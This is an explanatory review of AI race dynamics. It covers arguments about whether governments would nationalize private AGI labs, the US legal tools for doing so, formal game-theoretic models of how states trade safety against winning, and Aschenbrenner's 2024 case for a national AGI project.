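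Declarations of the period took up the same idea. The Asilomar principles of 2017, which many AI researchers endorsed, included a version of Bostrom's common good principle. In its draft Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. But such a promise reduces hostility only towards rivals that a lab already trusts. Musk, Sutskever and Brockman had all feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they were unlikely to have described DeepMind as value-aligned. Musk's evidence could be thin. According to the *Book review*, he called Hassabis an evil genius because of a computer game that Hassabis had once worked on.

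### Knowing more about rivals can be more dangerous

A leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions that it might otherwise have kept. Bostrom repeats this result from the team model in a note, with the caution that it comes from "one simple model". His own view depends on what a lab reveals:

| What a lab shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good, provided that they don't give away too much else |
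| Goals and governance | Generally good, because they help rivals to trust each other |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may get worse |
| Science and source code | Likely to make the race closer, though this matters less while advanced AI is far off |

Ignorance can also make a race worse. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A lab that follows this rule will hurry to beat a rival that may be much weaker than it thinks. Teams in the 2013 model don't overestimate their rivals in this way, because they know the true range of capabilities and how likely each value is, even when they can't see each other's.

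### A leader can spend its lead on safety

Some safety work may be impossible until the rest of the AI is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines a control system that takes six months to design, install and test once the AI is otherwise fully functional. A lab with a nine-month lead could do this work and still finish three months ahead. If its lead were only two months, it would probably have to choose between skipping the work and letting a less careful rival overtake it.

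A lead is also useful if safe AI performs worse. Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader far enough ahead could accept the slower system for a while and use that time to improve it or to negotiate a worldwide ban on the unsafe kind.

This is why Bostrom worried about sharing source code, which would shorten the lead. The argument assumes that the leader knows it is ahead, can stay ahead while it pauses, and would rather use its lead to work on safety than extend it. The argument can also encourage racing, because anyone who trusts only their own lab to use a lead well will want that lab to be ahead. In July 2017, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he wrote, it could have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

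### Contestants who grasp the danger will hold back

A lab gains nothing by winning the race if its AI destroys the world. Suppose a reckless lab has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, but its AI has a 10 percent chance of being safe, so its chance of a safe victory is 6 percent. If greater care lowers its chance of finishing first to 40 percent but raises the chance that its AI is safe to 50 percent, its chance of a safe victory rises to 20 percent. *Superintelligence 28* makes a similar argument and concludes that competitors would typically spend less on safety than they would like, but more than the minimum. Brundage added that a company might also invest in safety because its researchers cared about it or its customers rewarded it.

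OpenAI's founders did talk about holding back. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018. He said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". But their understanding of the danger had also led them to enter the race. Altman thought nobody could stop AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to build it.

A lab that understands the danger in general can also underestimate the danger of its own work. Bostrom observed that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, because they get less objective feedback on it. He expected most groups to consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they were. In the same January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

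## 2013–2023: Would governments take over private AGI projects?

While DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for researchers, a few writers doubted that governments would let any company build AGI on its own. They expected a state takeover, in which a government gains control of a private AI project by seizure, contract, compulsion or merger. If they were right, the race between labs would become a race between states before any lab built AGI.

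### Early predictions

Two months after the team model appeared, Tomasik argued in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that militaries would have to be very naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. He expected the US military to eventually confiscate the leading project from a company like Google, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He admitted that the US government as a whole was slow and incompetent with computers, but thought the National Security Agency (NSA) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were at the cutting edge. He also cited the government's success with the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

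Tomasik saw three ways a private project might avoid a government takeover. An AI might improve itself so suddenly that nobody in government expected it. Developers might hide, though better surveillance would make this harder. Or they might move to a country that protected them, if other states tolerated this. He still thought it reasonably likely that governments would eventually control AI, "or at least partner closely with Google". Partnership differs from control because the government would need the company's continued cooperation.

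Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes Bostrom's prediction about nationalization from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, but he expected this to change if prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be close. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and governments might ban civilian work in sensitive areas. Agencies could follow the leading project by watching only the few with the most resources. Stopping everyone would be much harder, because Bostrom thought AI research required only a personal computer.

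Carrigan calls this politically naive, mainly because it assumes that technology companies don't already have ties to national security agencies. If they do, a government might get much of what it wants without taking ownership.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Altman wanted companies to show regulators what their systems could do without having to reveal how they did it. He added in passing that governments were "likely to out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously. He noted that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before, as with SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. But he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust and would need a new agency to regulate AI.

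### Hogarth and the DeepMind case

Governments could afford to outspend companies on AI, but they weren't doing so. The British investor Ian Hogarth reported in *AI Nationalism* (2018) that the US government spent $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016, while the largest technology companies spent an estimated $20–30 billion on AI. The leading companies were still spending only hundreds of millions on computing, so he thought even Canada or Singapore could compete in theory. He argued that states are slow to start but can then expand quickly, as the Manhattan Project did when it grew from nothing in 1941 to over 100,000 employees within three years.

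Hogarth listed nine things a government could do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most to the least common. Funding research came first and nationalization last, with investing in companies, becoming a major customer, and blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships in between. He expected governments to make much more use of the options towards the bottom of the list, and there were signs of this. Germany had failed to stop the Chinese takeover of the robot maker Kuka in 2016, but in early 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need its approval, and President Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the chip designer Qualcomm. These are weak evidence that nationalization would follow, because a government can decide who may buy a company without controlling what it builds.

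DeepMind was Hogarth's main example. He asked whether Britain should have blocked its sale to Google for £400 million in 2014, and whether it should now buy the lab back, perhaps for $5 billion or $50 billion. Few politicians were interested. Conservative MPs cited British Leyland, a carmaker the state had failed to rescue, and Labour's leaders cared more about railways and water. Hogarth also estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise nearly $500 million after 2014 to carry out similar plans independently.

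In this example, it is unclear which government would do the nationalizing, a problem Tomasik and Bostrom had passed over. DeepMind was based in London, but its Californian owner paid for its computers. A British purchase would also have added a player to the race, because Google would still have had its other lab, Google Brain. Hogarth still favoured a stronger British position because he hoped AI would eventually become a global public good and thought this more likely if smaller countries had some bargaining power.

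### Forms of takeover

People who predict "nationalization" may mean any of several measures. Secrecy orders and blocked purchases give a government only a veto, but writers often discuss them alongside stronger ones.

| Measure | What the government gains | Who sets the level of safety | Number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seizure** | Ownership of a lab | Officials | Same, if it takes one lab |
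| **Compulsion** | Goods, services or information | The company, except where the order applies | Same |
| **Exclusive contract** | All of a lab's work | The company, within the contract's terms | Same |
| **Forced merger** | One project in place of several | Whoever runs the merged project | Fewer |
| **Secrecy order** | A veto over publication | The company | Same |
| **Blocked foreign purchase** | A veto over the lab's owner | The company | More than if the sale went ahead |

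In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten tools already available under American law by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security reasons. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls came first, since the government was already using all three. The tools that might give the government power over a lab's work ranked much lower.

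The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Fischer and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine" how this would apply to AI software, because the act mostly covers things a country can run short of. It made more sense for hardware, since the government could demand specialised chips or priority in a private data centre. The act also provides for a reserve of industry experts who can serve in government during an emergency, but only if they volunteer.

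Secrecy orders looked even less useful. Under a 1951 law, the government can stop an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application, and violators face up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation but rarely get it, because they can't show what a secret invention would have earned. But the orders cover only patent applications, and AI researchers usually put their findings online as soon as they have them. Only 21 orders against private inventors were in force in 2020.

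The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further by making all information relevant to building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar law for AI very unlikely and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

None of the ten tools is designed to force companies to merge. Antitrust law can break up a company, and officials might offer not to enforce it against one that cooperated on national security, but the law limits such bargains. The law also limits outright seizure. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

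These judgements are more compatible with Bostrom's and Tomasik's views than they seem. Fischer and colleagues left out the president's wartime powers and any laws Congress might pass in a crisis. They repeatedly say that a tool is unlikely "outside of" a substantial rise in national security concerns, while Bostrom was describing what would happen after such a rise.

The Defense Production Act soon proved more useful than they expected. A month later, *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. President Biden then used it as the legal basis for much of his 2023 executive order on AI, according to Barnard's *The Defence production act and AI policy* (2024). The order required developers to report on their most powerful models, a much weaker measure than seizing them.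 But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might be able to use the same act to bring AGI development into a single government project.

### The calls of 2023

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some people began to recommend a government takeover. Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, argued for one in a Politico essay that Portside reposted as *There’s Only One Way To Control AI -- Nationalization* (2023). He wanted the federal government to take control of the most advanced models and put a "Humane AI Commission" of experts in charge of them. He compared leaving them to large technology companies to letting Westinghouse look after Truman's nuclear bombs. He rejected a pause because he thought China would gain most from it, and ordinary regulation because he thought Congress could not keep up.

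Jennings wrote that President Roosevelt temporarily nationalized parts of General Motors and Kaiser Shipyards during the Second World War, and cited this as a precedent. The comparison is shaky because both companies stayed in private hands and built weapons and ships mostly under government contracts. His figure for OpenAI's spending on Nvidia hardware, half a billion dollars for each new model, helps his case more because a project of that size would be hard to hide from a government.

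Others proposed that companies join a public project while keeping some independence. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond suggested giving participating companies clearance for a restricted tier of "Red" research. Rules on disclosing risky research would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) offered two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. OpenAI was thus openly considering being absorbed into a government project, though presumably on terms it would help negotiate.

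James Erwin, who worked for the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, replied to the advocates of nationalization in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (2023). After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and laboratories that had built the atomic bomb. Erwin blamed it for putting weapons ahead of cheap electricity, lying about nuclear tests and discrediting nuclear power. He also argued that the government delayed the internet by up to 17 years by restricting access to ARPANET, which Tomasik had counted among its successes. And in 1903, the government spent $1.6 million in today's money on Samuel Langley's flying machines, which crashed into the Potomac shortly before the Wright brothers flew on a budget of about $70,000.

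Erwin's examples are mostly about how fast technology advances. Someone who thinks labs are moving too quickly might welcome a slow government project, as long as no foreign rival overtook it. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety record is a bigger problem for Jennings, whose whole reason for nationalizing AI was to make it safer.

### What a takeover changes in a race model

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to encourage teams to merge, and a government could force them to. But governments might be more hostile to each other than the labs they replaced, which would increase e, the enmity between players. This table compares the risk of disaster with five labs and with two governments that have taken over all the labs, using the formulas of the 2013 team model with a maximum capability µ of 1.

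| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five friendly labs, e = 0.1** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| **Five rival labs, e = 0.5** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| **Two governments, e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **Two governments, e = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If enmity stays at 0.5, the takeovers make the race much safer. If it doubles to 1, most of the benefit disappears, or all of it if information is public. If the labs were friendly to begin with (an enmity of 0.1), replacing them with two hostile governments makes the race far more dangerous. The effect of a takeover therefore depends heavily on how hostile the labs were. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, which suggests that their enmity was above 0.1.

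A takeover helps when the leading lab's closest competitor is domestic, but may do harm when that competitor is foreign. Suppose that everyone's capability is public, two American labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a foreign lab has 0.5. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is its lead of 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. If the US government merges the American labs, the lead grows to 0.4, so the merged project can choose a safety level of 0.4 even if e rises to 1. Now suppose that the foreign lab has 0.8 and the second American lab has 0.5. The merger leaves the lead at 0.1, and if enmity again rises to 1, the safety level falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

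These examples assume that a merged project is no more capable than its best lab, which is probably wrong. Bostrom had argued that competing teams can't share insights about safety. Tomasik replied that they don't share insights about capabilities either, so collaboration might speed up both. A government would also bring money. In the forum discussion *Should we nationalize AI development?*, one participant compared annual US government spending of about $6 trillion with Alphabet's $0.2 trillion. Hogarth thought serious state involvement could raise investment in AI to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level. A national project might therefore have a larger lead to use for safety work, but also less time before it reached a dangerous level of capability.

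A government has more reason than a company to care about harm to the public. The same participant accepted this, but thought that governments at the time cared much less than the leading labs about AI causing human extinction, and knew much less about it. The questioner replied that a national project would hire the labs' former employees, who did know about it. But those employees would be advising officials, and might find it harder to refuse an order or resign in public.

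The questioner hoped that a national project could present itself as a project for all humanity and invite talented people from every country. The reply was that Washington talked most loudly about staying ahead of China, while labs at least talked about benefiting everyone. Two governments in a new cold war might also sabotage each other's projects, as the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a similar trade-off. Government control could mean that fewer people control dangerous AI, but those people would have more power, and the race could become more hostile.

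If the government merged two American labs, they would no longer need an agreement with each other, because their new director could order them to cooperate. An agreement with a foreign lab would be at risk. A government that had seized OpenAI to stay ahead of China would be unlikely to honour the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival if that rival were Chinese. Tomasik, however, thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate at all.

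Governments can also help labs agree without taking them over. Barnard points out that the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements that antitrust law would normally forbid. That could remove one of the main obstacles to a joint pause while leaving each lab in charge of its own work.

### Why it might not happen

Price is an obstacle, and it rises the longer a government waits. Even Hogarth's lowest guess for DeepMind was several times what Google had paid four years earlier. *Soft Nationalization* (2024) puts private funding of the leading AI companies at over $1 trillion, and argues that a new Manhattan Project, such as the one Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that year, is legally, politically and practically unlikely. It predicts that the government will gain influence over the labs gradually instead. A trillion dollars is about a sixth of what the US government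 spends in a year, so a country that believed its survival was at stake could find the money, but spending that much as a precaution would be much harder to justify.

A government that seized a lab might also lose the researchers who made it valuable. Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the most advanced AI research. In 2018, over 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Fischer and colleagues expected few top researchers to volunteer for government service unless the security situation changed radically. Jade Leung, however, predicted in GovAI's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* that researchers' political influence would shrink and that some companies would sell AI to the state with little friction.

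A government has less reason to take over an AGI project if the company is willing to sell to it. Armed forces depend on steel, electricity and jet engines, and mostly buy them from private firms. They keep the final design of a weapon secret but, except with nuclear weapons, leave the rest of the industry alone. This argument is good if AGI is a similar ingredient that needs a lot of further work before it is militarily useful. It is much weaker if the model itself is the decisive weapon, because anyone who can copy the weights has most of the weapon, and the government would want to guard the weights itself.

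Companies can also resist nationalization. Dafoe (2019) posed research questions about the leverage that the American government and AI companies have over each other. Google spent $5.93 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2017, more than any other corporation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Companies can use the same argument against nationalization if officials believe that private companies are the country's best hope of staying ahead.

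Public ownership has little political support in the United States. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier calls state control of private enterprise "anathema" in American political culture and prefers publicly funded AI alongside the companies' products. In a race model, a public lab that tried to match the leading companies would be another team.

Finally, a government may not understand what is happening until it is too late, as in Tomasik's first exception. Jennings recalled a member of Congress who thought, around 2017, that AI was a fad. By 2026, officials were paying much closer attention. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Altman said that month that a government AGI project might be better but did not seem "super likely", according to Slashdot's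 *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* (2026).

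## 2018–2023: Formal models with states as the players

Scholars of international relations treated the race as one between countries even though governments had not taken over the labs. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The scholars also had decades of research on arms races to draw on.

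Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, drew up a research agenda for the new field. He named four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. It could help totalitarian governments stay in power permanently, or tempt a great power into a preventive war. Misaligned systems could cause human extinction. Competition could also gradually force everyone to give up what they valued to keep up. Dafoe defined a technology race as one in which being ahead of others brings large gains, a definition that fits companies as well as states. But he expected security to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations once AI offered a strategic military benefit.

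Zwetsloot's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) is a reading list that grew out of a two-week boot camp at Yale on arms control and arms races. It covers bargaining, deterrence and inspections, but almost none of the readings on these topics mention AI.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the story of an AI race as a danger in its own right, because governments that believe in a race may start one. They looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration instead. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also argued that the "AI arms race" story created new risks. Formal models can't easily capture this worry, because they normally take the players' hostility as given.

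### What states know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the 2013 team model. Its two players are states, though an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), called them "actors". The model gives the states few powers that a company lacks.

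Most of the model is the same as in 2013. Each state has a random capability between 0 and µ. Capability here stands for things like national income and military spending, and a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its chosen safety level, s. The winner's risk of disaster is again 1 − s, and the payoffs again depend on enmity, e.

The new ingredient is luck. In 2013, the team with the highest score always won. Here, State 1's chance of winning is:

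1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably better performance brings victory. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck shrinks to zero and the model becomes equivalent to the 2013 model.

Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose a safety level of s. If one reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the state gains mesε/4. But it already had an even chance of winning, and its technology is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(me), so each state chooses that safety level, or 1 if the formula gives more than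 1. If e is 0.9, each chooses 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.44 when m is 5. When m is 2, both are completely safe. In the 2013 model, the same two states would take no precautions.

In the 2013 paper's model, information made a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested this in the same three cases: no information, private information and public information. In their main example, µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. For these values, the 2013 formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of disaster of 0.20 with no information and 0.49 with either private or public information. When luck is included, public information is safer than private information if m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

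If rival states learn each other's capabilities and the gap is large, the weaker state may stop taking risks and the stronger one can be careful. If the gap is small, both sacrifice safety. Luck weakens this second effect, because a small sacrifice of safety then makes little difference to who wins. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck matters more.

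The 2013 warning therefore holds only in part. A race in which states know their own capabilities is never safer than one in which they know no one's. But letting them know each other's capabilities as well can reduce the risk, especially early on, when nobody knows which research will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to do, and the race became more secretive and dangerous. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help at first but do harm near the end. The harm could come sooner if progress comes mainly from scaling up existing systems, because the researchers expect decisiveness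 to be high when a new technology is a version of an old one.

Their other historical cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own because it thought it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate information might have prevented this. But most of the build-up came after the Americans learned that they were ahead. By 1961 they knew that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

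The researchers also say that Sputnik, the first satellite, took American policymakers by surprise in 1957 and started the space race. In Dafoe's account, American intelligence knew all about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that Sputnik was unimportant. If Dafoe is right, public alarm pushed the government into a race it did not want, which a model with one decision-maker per country can't represent.

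Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser cause a disaster too, since both sides may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. In the main example, with no information and no luck, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.56 if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. In another variation, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, by analogy with research on military casualties, that autocracies may mind less. In this variation, a democracy facing a reckless autocracy becomes less careful itself.

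### Safer technology and bigger risks

States in that model choose a safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide in each period whether to use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of every period. A state can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology always works and is perfectly safe.

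The first state to use the technology successfully wins and gets 0. The loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so a state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If one state uses a more powerful version, it gets the first chance both to win and to cause a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues found that making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, e is 0.3, the leader is at the second level of knowledge and the laggard is at the first. Each has a 25 percent chance of moving up in any period, and using a weaker version than necessary carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The states' behaviour changes when the risk from the most powerful version passes about 17 and 20 percent. The model's rules imply these overall risks:

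| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **22%** | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version. | 4% |
| **18%** | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use their most powerful version. | 9% |
| **16%** | Both use their most powerful version immediately. | 17% |
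| **6%** | Both use their most powerful version immediately. | 6% |

When the most powerful version is very dangerous, neither state uses it. A modest improvement in safety tempts both to use it, and the risk from the extra use outweighs the improvement. Once both states are using it, further improvements help. But in this example, even reducing the risk from 22 to 6 percent leaves the world slightly worse off than before. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They suggest it could happen with fully autonomous weapons, if governments that have held back for fear of accidents decide that partial progress has made the weapons safe enough.

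In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research can still reduce risk when states are very hostile, because such states may already be willing to use the technology while it is dangerous. Safety improvements are more likely to increase risk when enmity is low. This complicates Bostrom's advice that sharing safety techniques is good, though he was writing about labs and Stafford and colleagues mainly have weapons in mind. But the mathematics is not specific to states, and a company might also release a product because a partial fix had made it look acceptable.

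The model also suggests that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those hopelessly behind give up, but a runner who is some way behind may see a short cut as the only chance of winning. Similarly, a laggard with high enmity and a fairly effective technology may use it before understanding it. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so the overall risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

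In the 2013 model, a large lead lets the leader be careful, and a reckless laggard is dangerous only if it wins. In the later model, a desperate laggard can cause a disaster while it is still behind. The leader may respond by using its own technology sooner, to end the race before that happens. So a lead gives a state time for safety work only if its rival is also willing to wait.

Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding from their model that other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader get further ahead. In the model, changing the gap can raise or lower the risk, whereas reducing enmity never raises it.

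### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also be able to get a laggard to stop by offering something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, named their proposal after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

Their model has two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, both decide whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may lead to a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings a regular benefit, which goes entirely to the leader until the laggard has the same knowledge and is then split equally. Any discovery could also be the last one needed for "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the winner a benefit in every later period and imposes a cost on the loser. At the end of each period,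 the leader can share some of its knowledge.

Without an agreement, the states may race until one of them wins. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they return to racing permanently. The leader is guaranteed to win, the laggard gets free technology, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is doing research.

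In Stafford and Trager's main example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind:

- **One behind:** The laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- **Two behind:** Both accept.
- **Three or more behind:** The leader refuses, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries.

They call this the Goldilocks effect. It doesn't always occur. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, for example, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without being paid.

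Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach, although in most race models a larger difference between winning and losing makes cooperation harder. In the main example, losing lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If losing lowers it by only 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader is not worried enough about losing to share anything.

The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would fall further behind in every period it stayed out of the race. Eventually its threat to start racing again would no longer be credible, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse from the start. Sharing technology keeps the threat credible. Stafford and Trager also found that the deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research, or if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

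Because states here meet repeatedly, they can use what they know about each other to punish cheating, which makes promises more believable. Information has no such use in the 2013 model, where teams choose only once.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. At first, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted only to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected, including some that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

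It is uncertain how much of this was due to the bargain. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also discouraged countries from building bombs, and that some studies link civilian nuclear help to a higher chance of seeking weapons. A more serious problem with the comparison is that countries that signed the treaty were accepting a world in which others already had the bomb, and several were under an ally's protection. A laggard in AI would have to stand aside while its rival got something new. In the main example, the leader has only a 4 percent chance of reaching transformative AI in any period, so the laggard can expect many years of free technology before it loses. A government that expected the breakthrough soon, and feared that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, would find the same offer much less attractive.

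### Force, theft and companies

In these models, no state can attack another. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a country may go to war to stop a rival's technological rise, but they study accidents instead. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later research. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a worried leader can stop a reckless laggard only by winning first. Stafford and colleagues compare this motive to that for a preventive attack.

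The states in these models also can't steal each other's discoveries. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that their public information case could represent a world in which spying makes secrets impossible, but spies in that world learn only how capable a rival is. Soviet spies brought home knowledge that probably sped up their country's atomic bomb by a year or two. Theft would also undermine Stafford and Trager's deal, because a laggard that could steal the leader's discoveries would have less reason to give up research in return for them.

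All three models began with two players, although Stafford and colleagues also tried three or more. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had predicted many AI races, involving many countries and some armed groups, because AI is software with both civilian and military uses. A two-player model may be a reasonable simplification for the most advanced systems, which few countries can afford to build, but it suits cheap military uses of AI less well.

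These models treat companies as part of the state. Stafford and Trager count private research as a country's own if the government can control access to it, for instance through export controls. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability at the start because, they argue, races are usually too short for governments to increase their military budgets much. Neither model allows for a sudden change in a state's capability, which could happen if its government took over the country's leading labs halfway through a race.

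Companies can also give away technology that their government wants to keep. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argued that if military uses of AI grow out of commercial technology, they may spread quickly and give the first country to develop them only a small advantage. That would lower the stakes of the race but also weaken the leader's bargaining position. If an American company published its latest discoveries, China would get them without promising anything in return.

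## 2024: A national AGI project and the regime type of the winner

The formal models with states as players treated enmity as a number and did not explain why one country would fear another's success. In 2024, several influential Americans gave a reason to fear China's success, arguing that China is a dictatorship and that winning the race might let it dominate the world permanently. Their argument made regime type (whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy) one of the main things at stake.

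### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year, so he expected superintelligence by 2030.

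His main evidence that this would decide wars was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

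He also thought Americans were complacent about China. Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. Western labs' better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expected China to steal the algorithms unless the labs improved their security.

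In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner describes what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Robots could police the population, AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty, and an army of obedient machines would never stage a coup. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can notice and correct its mistakes, so his case doesn't depend on American values being the right ones.

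He concluded that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, and mocked the alternative by comparing it to "letting Uber just improvise" the atomic bomb. In another chapter, *The Project*, he expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The labs might have the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin has. He thought only a government could keep out Chinese spies, provide a proper chain of command and make wartime decisions about safety. He compared the coming shift to the early weeks of Covid, when American politicians went from dismissing the virus to spending more than a tenth of national income on it.

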